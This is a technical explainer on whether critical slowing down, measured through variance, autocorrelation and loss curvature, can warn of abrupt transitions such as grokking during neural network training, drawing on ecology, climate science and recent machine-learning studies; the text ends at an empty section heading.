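# Critical slowing down and early-warning statistics in neural network training

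## What critical slowing down is and why it might announce training transitions

Critical slowing down occurs when a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as its current state loses stability. According to this theory, a fish stock close to collapse takes longer to recover from a bad year than one far from collapse. Because each disturbance lingers, fluctuations also become larger and last longer. Ecologists, climate scientists and physicians look for these changes in their data because a system's average state often changes very little before an abrupt shift.

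Neural networks change abruptly too. A network can stay at one level of performance for thousands of training steps and then acquire a new ability within a comparatively short stretch. A training transition is any abrupt change, within one training run, in what a network can do or how it computes. There is a decent mathematical reason to think that fluctuations during training could sometimes show that a transition is coming while the average loss, the usual measure of progress, shows no sign of it. But the mathematics applies only if training meets certain conditions, and it is far from obvious that training meets all of them.

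### The parts of training that matter here

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and training changes the weights to reduce the loss. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a batch, a small random sample of the training examples, because computing it over all the data at every step would take too long. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. The difference between a batch's gradient and the gradient over all the data, called gradient noise, keeps the weights jittering even when the average loss has stopped falling. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly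 at each step and so keeps changing the network after it has fitted its training examples.

The shape of the loss around the current weights also matters. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature in each direction. The loss curves steeply in directions with large eigenvalues and is nearly flat where the eigenvalue is close to zero. Sharpness is the largest of these eigenvalues.

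Research in this field often studies two training transitions. One is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training examples. As *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) describes it, accuracy on the training examples saturates early, while accuracy on unseen examples stays poor and then, after a delay, improves abruptly. The delay depends heavily on the learning rate. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports experiments on SCAN, a task in which a network turns written commands into sequences of actions. Grokking took about 1,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and about 115,000 steps at 0.00001.

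The other transition is the formation of induction heads in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. An attention head is a component that lets a transformer use information from earlier positions in a text. An induction head continues a repeated pattern by copying what came next the last time. If "telescope" followed "Kepler" earlier in the text, the head makes "telescope" more likely after the next "Kepler".

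### Why recovery slows near a bifurcation

A resting state is a value at which a system stays unless something disturbs it. The state is stable if small displacements from it decay, as they do for a ball at the bottom of a valley. The rate of this decay is the recovery rate, and its inverse is the relaxation time. A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in conditions creates, destroys or destabilises a system's resting states.

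The simplest bifurcation that produces a sudden jump is the fold. One equation captures it:

dx/dt = m − x²

Here x is the state of the system and m is an outside condition that changes slowly. When m is positive, the system has two resting states, x = +√m and x = −√m. The state at +√m is stable because x returns to it after a small disturbance in either direction. The state at −√m is unstable and marks the lower edge of the region from which x returns to +√m. Below that edge, x decreases without limit. As m shrinks, the two resting states approach each other, merge at m = 0, and no longer exist once m is negative. In a fuller model, x would then move to some other stable state, perhaps far away.

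We can find the recovery rate by substituting x = √m + y into the equation, where y is a small displacement. This gives dy/dt = −2√m·y − y². When y is small, the y² term is negligible, so the displacement decays exponentially at the rate 2√m. This rate falls smoothly to zero as m does.

The argument depends little on the particular equation. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, derives the same slowing from a closely related model and credits the general result, for any continuous model that approaches a fold, to a 1984 paper by C. Wissel. In a system with many variables, the relevant recovery rate is that of the slowest-recovering direction. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* expresses this in terms of the leading eigenvalue, which tends towards zero at the bifurcation.

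Nobody can give the climate a standard push and time its recovery, so the method relies on the disturbances that a system receives anyway. Suppose that random noise of strength s acts on x all the time. The noise adds variance at the rate s², and recovery removes variance at twice the recovery rate times the variance already present. The two balance when

variance = s² / (4√m).

The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and itself one measurement earlier. If dt is the time between measurements, a fraction exp(−2√m·dt) of any displacement remains at the next measurement, and this fraction is the autocorrelation. The values below are for dt = 0.1.

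| m | Stable state | Recovery rate | Relaxation time | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 s² | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 s² | 0.90 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.25 s² | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 s² | 0.98 |

Between the first row and the last, the recovery rate drops from 2 to 0.2, the variance grows tenfold, and the autocorrelation rises from 0.82 to 0.98. Most of the rise in variance comes late. When m has covered three quarters of the distance to the bifurcation, the variance has only doubled, which is easy to miss in a short, noisy record.

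Ecosystem models behave in much the same way. Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population, once at a low harvest rate and once near the rate that causes collapse. The standard deviation of the population's fluctuations rose from 0.016 to 0.091, and the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90.

The size of the effect depends on the type of bifurcation. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) gives the scaling for the standard types. Near a fold, the variance grows as the inverse square root of the distance to the bifurcation, which is the √m above. Near a transcritical bifurcation, where two resting states cross and exchange stability, it grows as the inverse of the distance, so reducing the distance by a factor of 100 raises the variance 100-fold, compared with 10-fold near a fold. The inverse scaling also holds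 for the pitchfork bifurcation, where one resting state splits, and the Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to an oscillation.

All of these formulas assume weak noise. In the fold with s = 0.1 and m = 0.01, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16, while the border of the stable region is only 0.2 below the resting state. Ordinary fluctuations would have pushed the system over the border before m got that low, so the formula does not apply there. If there is a second stable state on the other side and the noise is strong enough to bring the system back, the system flickers, meaning that it switches repeatedly between the two states before settling in one. *Echoes Before Collapse* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) lists records of flickering from ancient climates, lakes and hibernating animals, but also notes that flickering does not precede every transition.

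Physicists describe much the same effect in terms of order parameters and susceptibility. An order parameter is a quantity that is near zero on one side of a transition and clearly non-zero on the other. For grokking, an obvious candidate is the amount by which accuracy on unseen examples exceeds chance, although *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* calls a proper order parameter elusive and proposes one computed from gradients. Susceptibility is how strongly an order parameter responds to a small push. In the fold, raising m by a tiny amount moves the resting state √m by that amount divided by 2√m, so the susceptibility is 1/(2√m). Multiplying this by s²/2 gives back the variance, which illustrates a general rule that susceptibility in equilibrium is proportional to the order parameter's variance. Researchers can therefore also look for a transition by measuring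 the variance across many copies of a system at one moment, instead of following one copy through time.

### From the theory to a procedure

Researchers began applying the theory to data at the end of the 2000s. In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008) examined records of eight ancient climate shifts and found that autocorrelation rose before all eight. In a review a year later, Scheffer and colleagues combined such findings with evidence from lakes, deserts and medicine, where the variance of a brain recording can increase minutes before an epileptic seizure. They argued that otherwise unrelated systems could share these warning signs because the mathematics near a bifurcation is the same for all of them.

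Most later work follows the procedure that Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) set out in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*. They simulated a grazed resource for 1,000 time steps, slowly raising the grazing rate until the resource collapsed at about step 970. They then treated the series as if it were field data.

1. Cut the series off before the transition, and make sure that the measurements are evenly spaced.
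2. Detrend it, which means subtracting a smoothed version of the series so that only the fluctuations remain. Dakos and colleagues smoothed over a width of 10% of the series.
3. Slide a window along what is left, here one of 485 points, and compute the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation inside the window at each position.
4. Test whether these values trend upwards. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of window positions and takes the share of pairs in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. A value of 1 means an unbroken rise, and 0 means no trend.
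5. Repeat everything with other window lengths and smoothing widths, to see whether the trend survives.
6. Generate artificial series that have the same general statistical character but no approaching transition, and count how often they produce a trend as strong.

The last step is necessary because neighbouring windows share most of their data, so even random variation in a statistic looks smooth and can be mistaken for a trend. For autocorrelation, the simulated collapse gave a tau of 0.944, and Dakos and colleagues put the probability of such a trend arising by chance at 0.001 or less. For the standard deviation, the probability was 0.073. Skewness, the lopsidedness of the fluctuations, should also change near a fold, but its probability was 0.8, so it gave no evidence of a trend. A training log is unlikely to give clearer results than this simulation, which had a known bifurcation, a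 slow approach and nearly a thousand clean data points.

Some choices in the recipe can produce a false result or hide a real one. If the smoothing follows the data too closely, it removes the fluctuations that the variance should capture, and Dakos and colleagues found downward trends in the standard deviation when they smoothed over short widths. They also advise measuring at intervals shorter than the system's slowest relaxation time. In the fold at m = 0.01, measurements 0.1 apart have an autocorrelation of 0.98, but measurements 10 apart have one of 0.14. A laboratory that saves a network's weights every thousand steps could therefore miss a slowing that would be clear in weights saved every ten steps.

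Kendall's tau also has weaknesses. Masuda notes that no value of tau is a threshold for inferring a coming bifurcation, and that tau does not measure how far away the bifurcation is. Tau can come close to 1 even when no bifurcation is approaching, for instance when the noise grows. Another problem is that cutting a series off just before a transition, as in step 1, requires knowing where the transition is, which a person watching a training run does not know. This matters because the record of false and missed alarms in other sciences is mixed.

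### What must hold in training

The analogy with training is close. With a small learning rate and no noise, gradient descent moves the weights along dx/dt = −dL/dx, where L is the loss. The fold equation has this form, with L = x³/3 − m·x. The curvature of that loss at the stable state is 2√m, which equals the recovery rate. So for a network at a minimum of the loss, losing stability means that the loss flattens in some direction and an eigenvalue of the Hessian approaches zero. Gradient noise supplies the disturbances. Unlike climate scientists, who have only one climate to study, researchers can train the same network many times from different starting points.

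Some work on grokking already refers to critical slowing down. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks a network's spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of eigenvalues or similar values spreads out, and relates the number of steps left before grokking to the gap between this entropy and a threshold. The steps left vary as the gap to the power 1.65, which the paper describes as consistent with critical slowing down. In a fold whose condition m falls at a constant speed, the resting state approaches its final value as the square root of the time left, which would correspond to a power of 2, so the fit is loosely compatible with a fold. But it seems to be weak evidence that anything slowed down. The fit explains about half of the variation in the data and includes no recovery rate, variance over time or autocorrelation, and many processes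 that simply speed up towards their end would also give a power above 1.

A proper transfer of the method needs four things to be true of the training run.

**The network must be near a resting state.** Variance and autocorrelation are meant to measure fluctuations around that state. If the loss is still falling steeply, the fall inflates both statistics even when stability hasn't changed. Detrending helps if the trend is much slower than the fluctuations. The long plateau before grokking looks like the best case, since the network has fitted its training examples and its accuracy on unseen ones hardly changes. But weight decay still acts on the weights during the plateau, and they may still be moving even when accuracy is flat.

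**Some condition must change slowly.** In a lake, this might be the amount of phosphorus, which washes in year after year. In an ordinary training run, nobody deliberately changes such a condition, except perhaps by lowering the learning rate on a schedule. Otherwise, m would have to be something inside the network, such as the overall size of the weights as weight decay shrinks them, and other directions would have to settle quickly around it.

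In *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024) tested how slow the drift toward a transition must be by raising the power that drives a laser and giving the laser small kicks along the way. With the power held fixed at a series of values, recovery from brief kicks took longest at the threshold where the laser switches on. With the power rising, the slowest recovery came after the threshold. Theory predicted a delay of 1.6%, 3.2% and 6.4% of the threshold power as the speed of the rise doubled and doubled again, and the measurements partly agreed. A peak that comes after the threshold gives no advance notice of it. The problem gets worse near any bifurcation because the recovery rate goes to zero there, so a drift that starts out slow compared with recovery eventually becomes fast compared with it.

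Critical slowing down can be missed if the wrong variable is disturbed or measured. In an earlier attempt with the laser, the experimenters disturbed the pump power instead of the losses in the laser's cavity and saw no slowing below the threshold, because that disturbance never reached the variable that was losing stability. A network has millions of directions in which it could slow down, and perhaps only one matters for a given transition. A statistic that barely depends on that direction will stay flat however slowly the network recovers along it.

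**The noise must stay steady.** The variance in the fold is s²/(4√m), so doubling the noise strength s quadruples the variance even if m doesn't change. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues simulated six systems and compared runs that approached a transition with runs in which only the noise rose and fell. In most of the systems, variance distinguished the two no better than chance. Autocorrelation is a useful cross-check because, as Dakos and colleagues observe, an increase in outside noise raises the variance but doesn't change the system's memory, which autocorrelation measures.

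Noise makes these statistics harder to interpret in neural network training. Gradient noise depends on both the batch size and the weights, so it can change during a run even when the settings are fixed. The reported loss also comes from a new batch at each step, so it would fluctuate even if the weights were fixed. This batch-to-batch fluctuation is unrelated to recovery and lowers the measured autocorrelation.

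**Lost stability must cause the transition.** This is the most important condition and the hardest to check from a training log. An unusually large disturbance can also push a system out of a perfectly stable state, and Scheffer and colleagues expect no warning in that case. Training transitions might happen this way, or in other ways that involve no weakening beforehand. Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describes transitions with the opposite signs, where the valley becomes narrower and steeper beforehand, so variance and autocorrelation both fall. A rise in both doesn't prove that a resting state is about to disappear, because Scheffer and colleagues note that the same signals can appear, in weaker form, near thresholds where a system changes quickly but smoothly and keeps its resting state.

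## How the noise of gradient descent behaves as the loss flattens

When the loss flattens in some direction, the update rule implies that SGD needs more steps to undo a displacement in that direction. It is much less certain that the weights will also fluctuate more, because the gradient noise that disturbs them often weakens as the loss flattens. Their variance can therefore stay level, or even fall, while the network loses stability.

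### One direction with constant noise

Consider a single weight near a minimum of the loss. Let x be its displacement from the minimum and h the curvature there, so that the gradient is hx. Each batch adds noise g, which has mean zero and variance v and is independent from one batch to the next. With a learning rate of r, one step of SGD gives

new x = x − r(hx + g) = (1 − rh)x − rg.

Each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − rh and then adds fresh noise. Without the noise, a displacement would shrink to (1 − rh)ⁿ of its original size after n steps, so the relaxation time is about 1/(rh) steps when rh is small. The noise is independent of the current x, so it adds nothing to the correlation between successive values of x, and the lag-1 autocorrelation is 1 − rh.

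To find the variance V, suppose that the fluctuations have settled, so that V is the same before and after a step. The step multiplies the existing variance by (1 − rh)² and adds r²v:

V = (1 − rh)²V + r²v.

Collecting the terms in V gives V·rh(2 − rh) = r²v, and so

V = rv / (h(2 − rh)).

For r = 0.1 and v = 1, curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give variances of about 0.053, 0.50 and 5.0, and autocorrelations of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. This is the standard pattern of critical slowing down. (The formula also diverges at h = 2/r, where the steps are too long for a steep valley, but that is a different instability.)

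*Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) gives a more general formula that includes momentum, a common addition to SGD that carries part of each step into the next. Without momentum, the formula reduces to the one above. A typical momentum of 0.9 makes the variance about ten times larger when rh is small, but the variance still grows as 1/h.

Good evidence supports the formula in steep directions. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 6.6 million weights, made 50 copies of it and continued training each copy on different random batches. They measured the variance between the copies along the 20 steepest directions, where the curvature was about 50. At a learning rate of 0.001, the variance should in theory approach its final level over about 10 steps, and it took 9 to 11. At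 a learning rate of 0.01, the common approximation V = rv/(2h) fell about 23% short of the measured variance. The approximation replaces the formula's factor of 2 − rh with 2, which accounts for a gap of about that size.

The formula also implies that fluctuations can grow a lot while the loss barely changes, so they can be missed by watching only the loss. Fluctuations along one direction raise the average loss by hV/2, which equals rv/(4 − 2rh) if the noise is constant. In the example above, this is 0.026 at h = 1 and 0.025 at h = 0.01. The weight moves about ten times as far from the minimum in the flatter case, but the lower curvature almost cancels the effect on the loss. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (Gross, Raulf and Räth, 2024) reports something similar in simulations. The loss settled at its final value while the weights were still moving along the flattest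 directions, because those directions contributed too little to the loss to show.

### Noise that weakens with the curvature

The calculation so far holds v fixed while h falls. In a neural network, v and h are connected because both depend on the same training examples.

The simplest case is a model with one weight w, which predicts wz from an input z and has a loss of half the squared error. An example with an error of e contributes ez to the gradient and z² to the curvature. If the errors are independent of the inputs and have a mean square of s², the gradient noise of a batch of B examples has variance s²h/B, where h is the average curvature. When the inputs are all close to zero, the loss is nearly flat and the gradients are nearly zero. Gross and colleagues derive the same proportionality between noise variance and curvature for single-layer linear networks with far more examples than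 weights. For practical networks, the relation is an empirical finding. Kühn and Rosenow review studies that found a close match between gradient noise and curvature in image classifiers and a reasonably good one in a transformer, although in theory even small errors in a network's predictions can break the relation.

If v = ch for some constant c, the variance is rc/(2 − rh), which approaches rc/2 as h falls to zero. If v = ch², the variance is rch/(2 − rh), which falls to zero along with h. The table repeats the earlier example with all three kinds of noise.

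| Curvature h | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance if v = 1 | Variance if v = h | Variance if v = h² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 5.0 | 0.050 | 0.00050 |

The autocorrelation doesn't depend on the strength of the noise, so it is the same in all three cases. A researcher who tracked only the variance would see a strong warning if v = 1, no warning if v = h, and apparently growing stability if v = h².

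Noise can also disappear altogether if a network can fit every training example exactly, because the gradient of every batch is then zero at the solution. Gross and colleagues show this for linear networks with more weights than examples. In networks with slightly fewer weights than examples, recovery slows while the noise fades. According to their formula for large networks, going from 2 examples per weight to 1.05 lowers the smallest curvature about 280-fold and lengthens the relaxation time by the same factor. Yet the weights fluctuated less in the networks closer to one example per weight. These were separate networks, not stages of one training run, but they show that recovery can slow almost without limit while the variance falls.

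This is a particular problem for grokking, because the gradient noise is probably weak on the plateau, after the network has fitted its training examples. Weight decay preserves some noise by keeping the fit from becoming perfect, but how much depends on the settings of the run.

There is also an effect in the opposite direction. Batches differ in their curvature as well as in their gradient at the minimum, and Ignashin and colleagues work out what follows. If the curvature varies between batches with variance k, the formula becomes

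V = rv / (h(2 − rh) − rk).

With r = 0.1, v = 1 and k = 0.1, the variance at h = 0.01 is 10 instead of 5.0. Below a curvature of about 0.005, the variance grows without limit even though the average loss still has a minimum. In this model, variance would give an earlier and stronger signal than the simple theory predicts. The autocorrelation remains 1 − rh as long as the variance is finite.

### Measurements along flat and steep directions

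The best-known measurements of how weights fluctuate come from Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The network had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 50 units each, connected by 2,500 weights. Once the loss was low and changing slowly, they recorded these weights at every step for 10 epochs (passes through all the training examples).

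Principal component analysis of the recorded weights found the direction in which they varied most, then the perpendicular direction in which they varied most, and so on. The weights drifted steadily along the leading direction and moved more like a random walk along the others. With the drift excluded, the leading 35 directions accounted for over 90% of the remaining variance.

Feng and Tu also measured the flatness of each direction. They moved the weights both ways along it until the loss reached e (about 2.7) times its starting value, and took the distance between the two end points as the flatness. Near a minimum, this distance is proportional to 1/√h, so a direction twice as flat has a quarter of the curvature. If the noise were constant, the variance of the weights along that direction should be four times as large. Feng and Tu instead found that the variance fell roughly as the flatness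 to the power −4, so a direction twice as flat had about one sixteenth of the variance.

The main run used batches of 50 examples and a learning rate of 0.1, and the power stayed close to −4 at other batch sizes and learning rates. The inverse relation also appeared in a network with four hidden layers, in convolutional networks (a common design for images), on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection, and with momentum or Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. But all of these networks were small, and the method may have shaped the result, since principal component analysis selects directions by their variance in a limited record. Kühn and Rosenow argue that the short record caused significant artefacts.

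### Explanations of the inverse relation

In Feng and Tu's explanation, each batch has its own loss, whose minimum lies slightly away from the minimum of the average loss, and each step moves the weights towards the current batch's minimum. These pushes are weak along flat directions. The pull back towards the average minimum is even weaker, and acts so slowly that Feng and Tu neglect it over the period of measurement. The variance then reflects only how much noise has built up. This theory predicts a power of −2, but they measured −4 and attribute the difference to their approximations.

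If the pull back is that slow, the fluctuations have not settled, and the formula for V does not yet apply. Ignashin and colleagues' explanation centres on this. In a nearly flat direction, the variance grows with training and is about r²vn after n steps. When noise is proportional to curvature, this growth is slow, so over a limited number of steps flat directions show less variance than steep ones. At a learning rate of 0.001, a direction with a curvature of 0.05, a thousandth of the steepest in their transformer, would need around 10,000 steps for its variance to approach a final level.

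They tested this on a network with 386 weights trained on MNIST and on a small language model trained on a simplified text task. Both were small enough for the researchers to compute the whole Hessian. They repeatedly restarted training from the same weights, 1,000 times for the MNIST network. As predicted, the variance between these runs levelled off along steep directions but was still growing along flat ones. This seems to be decent evidence that measurements like Feng and Tu's can underestimate the final variance along flat directions because the variance is still growing when it is measured.

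The larger transformer is less informative because the 20 directions had similar curvatures, between 46.5 and 55.8. The final variance hardly depended on curvature, as expected if noise is proportional to curvature, but constant noise would also have produced only a small difference over this range. The model had also learned little, with a validation loss of 6.63, and the team could not measure its flat directions.

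Kühn and Rosenow trace the low variance to the order in which training uses its examples. Most training code shuffles the examples and goes through all of them once before shuffling again. If the weights barely move during an epoch, the batch gradients average out to the full gradient, so the noise sums to zero over the epoch. This hardly matters in a steep direction, where a weight recovers from the push of each batch's noise long before the epoch ends. In a flat direction, the pushes accumulate and then cancel, so the weight drifts away and returns within the epoch.

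This limits both statistics. With K batches per epoch and no momentum, the variance cannot rise much above r²vK/6, and the autocorrelation levels off near 1 − 3/K. For r = 0.1, v = 1 and K = 1,000, the exact formula gives variances of 0.052, 0.41 and 1.3 at curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, compared with 0.053, 0.50 and 5.0 for independent batches. The autocorrelation cannot exceed about 0.997, however flat the loss becomes. Weights saved only at the end of each epoch would be even more misleading, because the noise has just cancelled, leaving little displacement to measure in flat directions.

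To test the theory, Kühn and Rosenow trained LeNet, an image network with about 137,000 weights, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They recorded the weights for another 20 epochs at a fixed learning rate, along the 5,000 Hessian directions with the highest curvature. Their theory predicted that the variance of the weights would behave differently above and below a curvature of roughly 0.4. The variance was nearly constant above that value, as expected with noise proportional to curvature. Below it, the variance fell in proportion to the curvature to the power 1.08; the theory predicted a power of 1. In terms of flatness, the measured power is about −2.2, which is much closer to what Feng and Tu predicted than to what they measured.

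However, sampling without replacement cannot be the only cause. Ignashin and colleagues drew every batch independently, so their noise should not cancel over an epoch. Zhang, Zhou and Xu (2021), in *Dropout in training neural networks*, removed batch noise by computing every gradient over all the training examples. Their noise came from dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, and they still found less variance along flatter directions. They also froze the weights, sampled 3,000 gradients under different random dropouts, and found that the gradients varied less along flatter directions. Because the weights were not moving, neither slow recovery nor a short record can explain this result, so the noise itself must have been weaker in those directions, at least for dropout.

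These explanations are fairly consistent with each other. The variance in any direction is roughly the noise added per step, r²v, multiplied by the number of steps over which noise can build up. In a steep direction, noise builds up for half the relaxation time. In a flat direction, the epoch or the record may end before then. The variance then depends on the strength of the noise rather than the speed of recovery, so it falls as the loss flattens when the noise is proportional to curvature.

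Gross and colleagues show that a network's structure can be enough to produce the inverse relation. They derive it for linear networks with two layers but do not find it in those with one. The smallest example has one weight in each layer, a and b, and multiplies its input by ab. The curvature along a is proportional to b², and so is the variance of the gradient noise along a. This proportionality alone would make the variance of a independent of b, but training corrects only the product ab, and the resulting fluctuations differ in size between the two weights. If a = 2 and b = 1, the curvature of the loss is four times greater along b than along a, and b also has four times the variance. So a network can show the inverse relation without any nonlinearity, even after its fluctuations have settled.

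Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks*, object that the loss is the wrong quantity to compare with the variance. They construct a different energy function, for which greater flatness always goes with greater variance, as in ordinary physics. The mathematics is sound, but it does not show that variance can serve as a warning. Their function is proportional to the inverse of the weights' covariance, so it describes the fluctuations and cannot show whether the loss is flattening. In their simulations they did not find Feng and Tu's inverse relation, and variance rose as their estimate of the curvature fell. But they calculated the curvature from the fluctuations by assuming that these had settled, which the later work disputes.

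The claim that gradient noise is weaker along flatter directions seems well supported, but the power of −4 is not well supported and may be due in large part to the short records and the choice of directions.

All of this evidence compares different directions at about the same stage of training, but an early warning depends on how the noise along one direction changes as that direction flattens. In the one-weight model above, the noise is s²h/B, and both the mean squared error s² and the curvature h can change during training. Feng and Tu found that the noise in their network weakened as the loss fell. The variance can therefore fall with the error while the curvature stays the same, or rise if weight decay pulls the network away from its fit. None of the studies above followed a single direction through a training transition, so how the noise behaves there is still an open question.

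### Why most directions are slow all the time

Autocorrelation avoids the problem of changing noise strength, but it is harder to interpret in a neural network because most directions recover slowly even when no transition is near. Critical slowing down is easiest to detect when a system that normally recovers quickly starts to recover slowly.

In the 386-weight network that Ignashin and colleagues studied, most eigenvalues of the Hessian were close to zero or slightly negative, and only a few directions had clearly positive curvature, the largest about 6. In their small language model, the largest eigenvalue was about 217, but most were again near zero. At a learning rate of 0.001, a curvature of 6 corresponds to an autocorrelation of 0.994, so every direction with positive curvature in the 386-weight network would have an autocorrelation between 0.994 and 1.

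These spectra come from trained networks, but their flat directions exist mainly because networks have many more weights than they need to specify what they compute, which is true from the start of training. A linear network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output has 5,050 weights, yet its output depends on only 100 combinations of them. At a minimum of the loss, the other 4,950 directions are perfectly flat. Many nonlinear networks have similar redundancies. In networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out doesn't change the output. The curvature along such a direction is zero at a minimum and small wherever the gradient is small, which includes most long plateaus.

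Weight decay adds the same small curvature to every direction, which guarantees some recovery, but that recovery can be extremely slow. In Kühn and Rosenow's LeNet experiment, which lasted 120,000 steps, a direction whose only curvature came from weight decay would have needed more than half a million steps to recover at the final learning rate.

This slowness also affects any statistic that mixes many directions. The autocorrelation of a mixture is the average of its parts' autocorrelations, weighted by each part's share of the variance. Suppose a mixture contains 1,000 directions with equal variance and the learning rate is 0.1. If 990 of them are almost perfectly flat and 10 have a curvature of 1, the mixture has an autocorrelation of 0.9990. If one of those 10 then flattens to a curvature of 0.01, a clear case of critical slowing down, the autocorrelation rises only to 0.9991. This change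 is too small to see in an ordinary training log. The inverse relation helps a little because it gives flat directions less weight in the average, but their large number counteracts this.

Flat directions can matter for what a network does. Kühn and Rosenow removed the parts of LeNet's weights that lay along the steepest directions and measured accuracy on unseen images. Removing the 35 steepest lowered accuracy from 63% to 54%, and removing 5,000 lowered it to 44%. It fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, only after they removed about 7,000. Much of what the network had learned therefore lay along directions that an analysis of the steepest few would leave out. If a training transition unfolds along directions that have been flat for thousands of steps, there may be no change in recovery to detect.

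### What still works under each kind of noise

The next table shows what happens to a single direction as its curvature falls towards zero. It assumes no momentum and a record long enough for the fluctuations to settle.

| Gradient noise | Order of examples | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Independent batches | Grows as 1/h | Rises to 1 |
| Proportional to h | Independent batches | Levels off | Rises to 1 |
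| Proportional to h² | Independent batches | Falls to zero | Rises to 1 |
| Constant | Each example once per epoch | Grows, then levels off | Rises to about 1 − 3/K |
| Proportional to h | Each example once per epoch | Nearly constant, then falls | Rises to about 1 − 3/K |

Variance alone is a reliable warning only in the first row and a partial one in the fourth. Autocorrelation rises in every row, so it is the better statistic if a researcher can record only one. For a network whose noise weakens with its curvature, the theory predicts that autocorrelation will rise while variance stays level or falls, a pattern that might look like a failed warning in ecology.

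Variance is more useful if researchers also measure the noise. They can freeze the weights at some point in training and estimate v from the gradients of many batches. If the batches are independent, r²v divided by the variance of the weights equals rh(2 − rh), from which they can calculate the curvature. Kühn and Rosenow use a related ratio, between the variance of the weights and the variance of their steps. They note that its predicted value does not depend on how noise and curvature are related. In their experiment, the ratio agreed reasonably well with the theory, but only after they subtracted a steady drift that continued long after the loss had settled.

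When recovery is slow, neighbouring values are almost identical, so differences in curvature are easier to see in correlations over longer gaps. At a learning rate of 0.001, curvatures of 6, 0.6 and 0.06 give lag-1 autocorrelations of 0.994, 0.9994 and 0.99994, but correlations of 0.55, 0.94 and 0.994 between measurements 100 steps apart. The measurements must still span many times the relaxation time, which is nearly 17,000 steps for a curvature of 0.06. A network could easily pass through a transition before there is enough data to estimate the correlation.

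A researcher can also measure recovery directly by copying a network, pushing the copy's weights slightly, and training both versions on the same batches in the same order. If the gradient noise doesn't depend on the weights, it is identical in both versions and cancels when the researcher subtracts one set of weights from the other. The difference along each direction then shrinks by the factor 1 − rh at every step, however strong the noise is. A random push would be of little use for this measurement because it would fall mostly on directions that are always flat, where the difference would barely shrink at any stage of training.

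## Curvature measurements before a transition

Besides variance and autocorrelation, researchers can measure the curvature of the loss, which doesn't depend on the strength of the noise. If a training transition works like a fold, the curvature in some direction should shrink to zero before the transition. Most published measurements, however, are of the largest curvature, which usually grows during training until the network is close to a different kind of instability.

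### Instability at low and at high curvature

With a learning rate of r and a curvature of h, each step of SGD multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − rh, so the displacement shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The factor approaches 1 as h falls to zero, which is called softening and happens at a fold. As h rises to 2/r, the edge of stability, the factor approaches −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side.

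The table uses constant noise, with r = 0.1 and v = 1 as before, so the upper limit is h = 20. The last column is the average loss that the fluctuations add.

| Curvature h | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.053 | 0.5 |
| 19.9 | −0.99 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

Recovery slows at both ends. At h = 0.1 and at h = 19.9, a displacement loses only 1% of its size per step, and the variance is the same. But the autocorrelation is 0.99 at h = 0.1 and −0.99 at h = 19.9. A detector that identifies softening by a rise in autocorrelation would wrongly indicate growing stability as the autocorrelation falls from 0 to −0.99.

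Relying only on the loss or on infrequently saved weights can lead to the opposite mistake, in which a network at the edge of stability appears to be softening. The loss depends on the square of the displacement, which is the same on both sides of the minimum. If the noise is Gaussian, the part of the loss due to this direction has an autocorrelation of (1 − rh)², or 0.98 at both ends of the table. Weights saved every 100 steps have an autocorrelation of 0.37 in both cases, because the sign flips an even number of times between measurements. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs the weights at successive steps or the curvature. The average loss also helps, since it rises sharply near the upper limit and hardly changes during softening.

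### Training at the edge of stability

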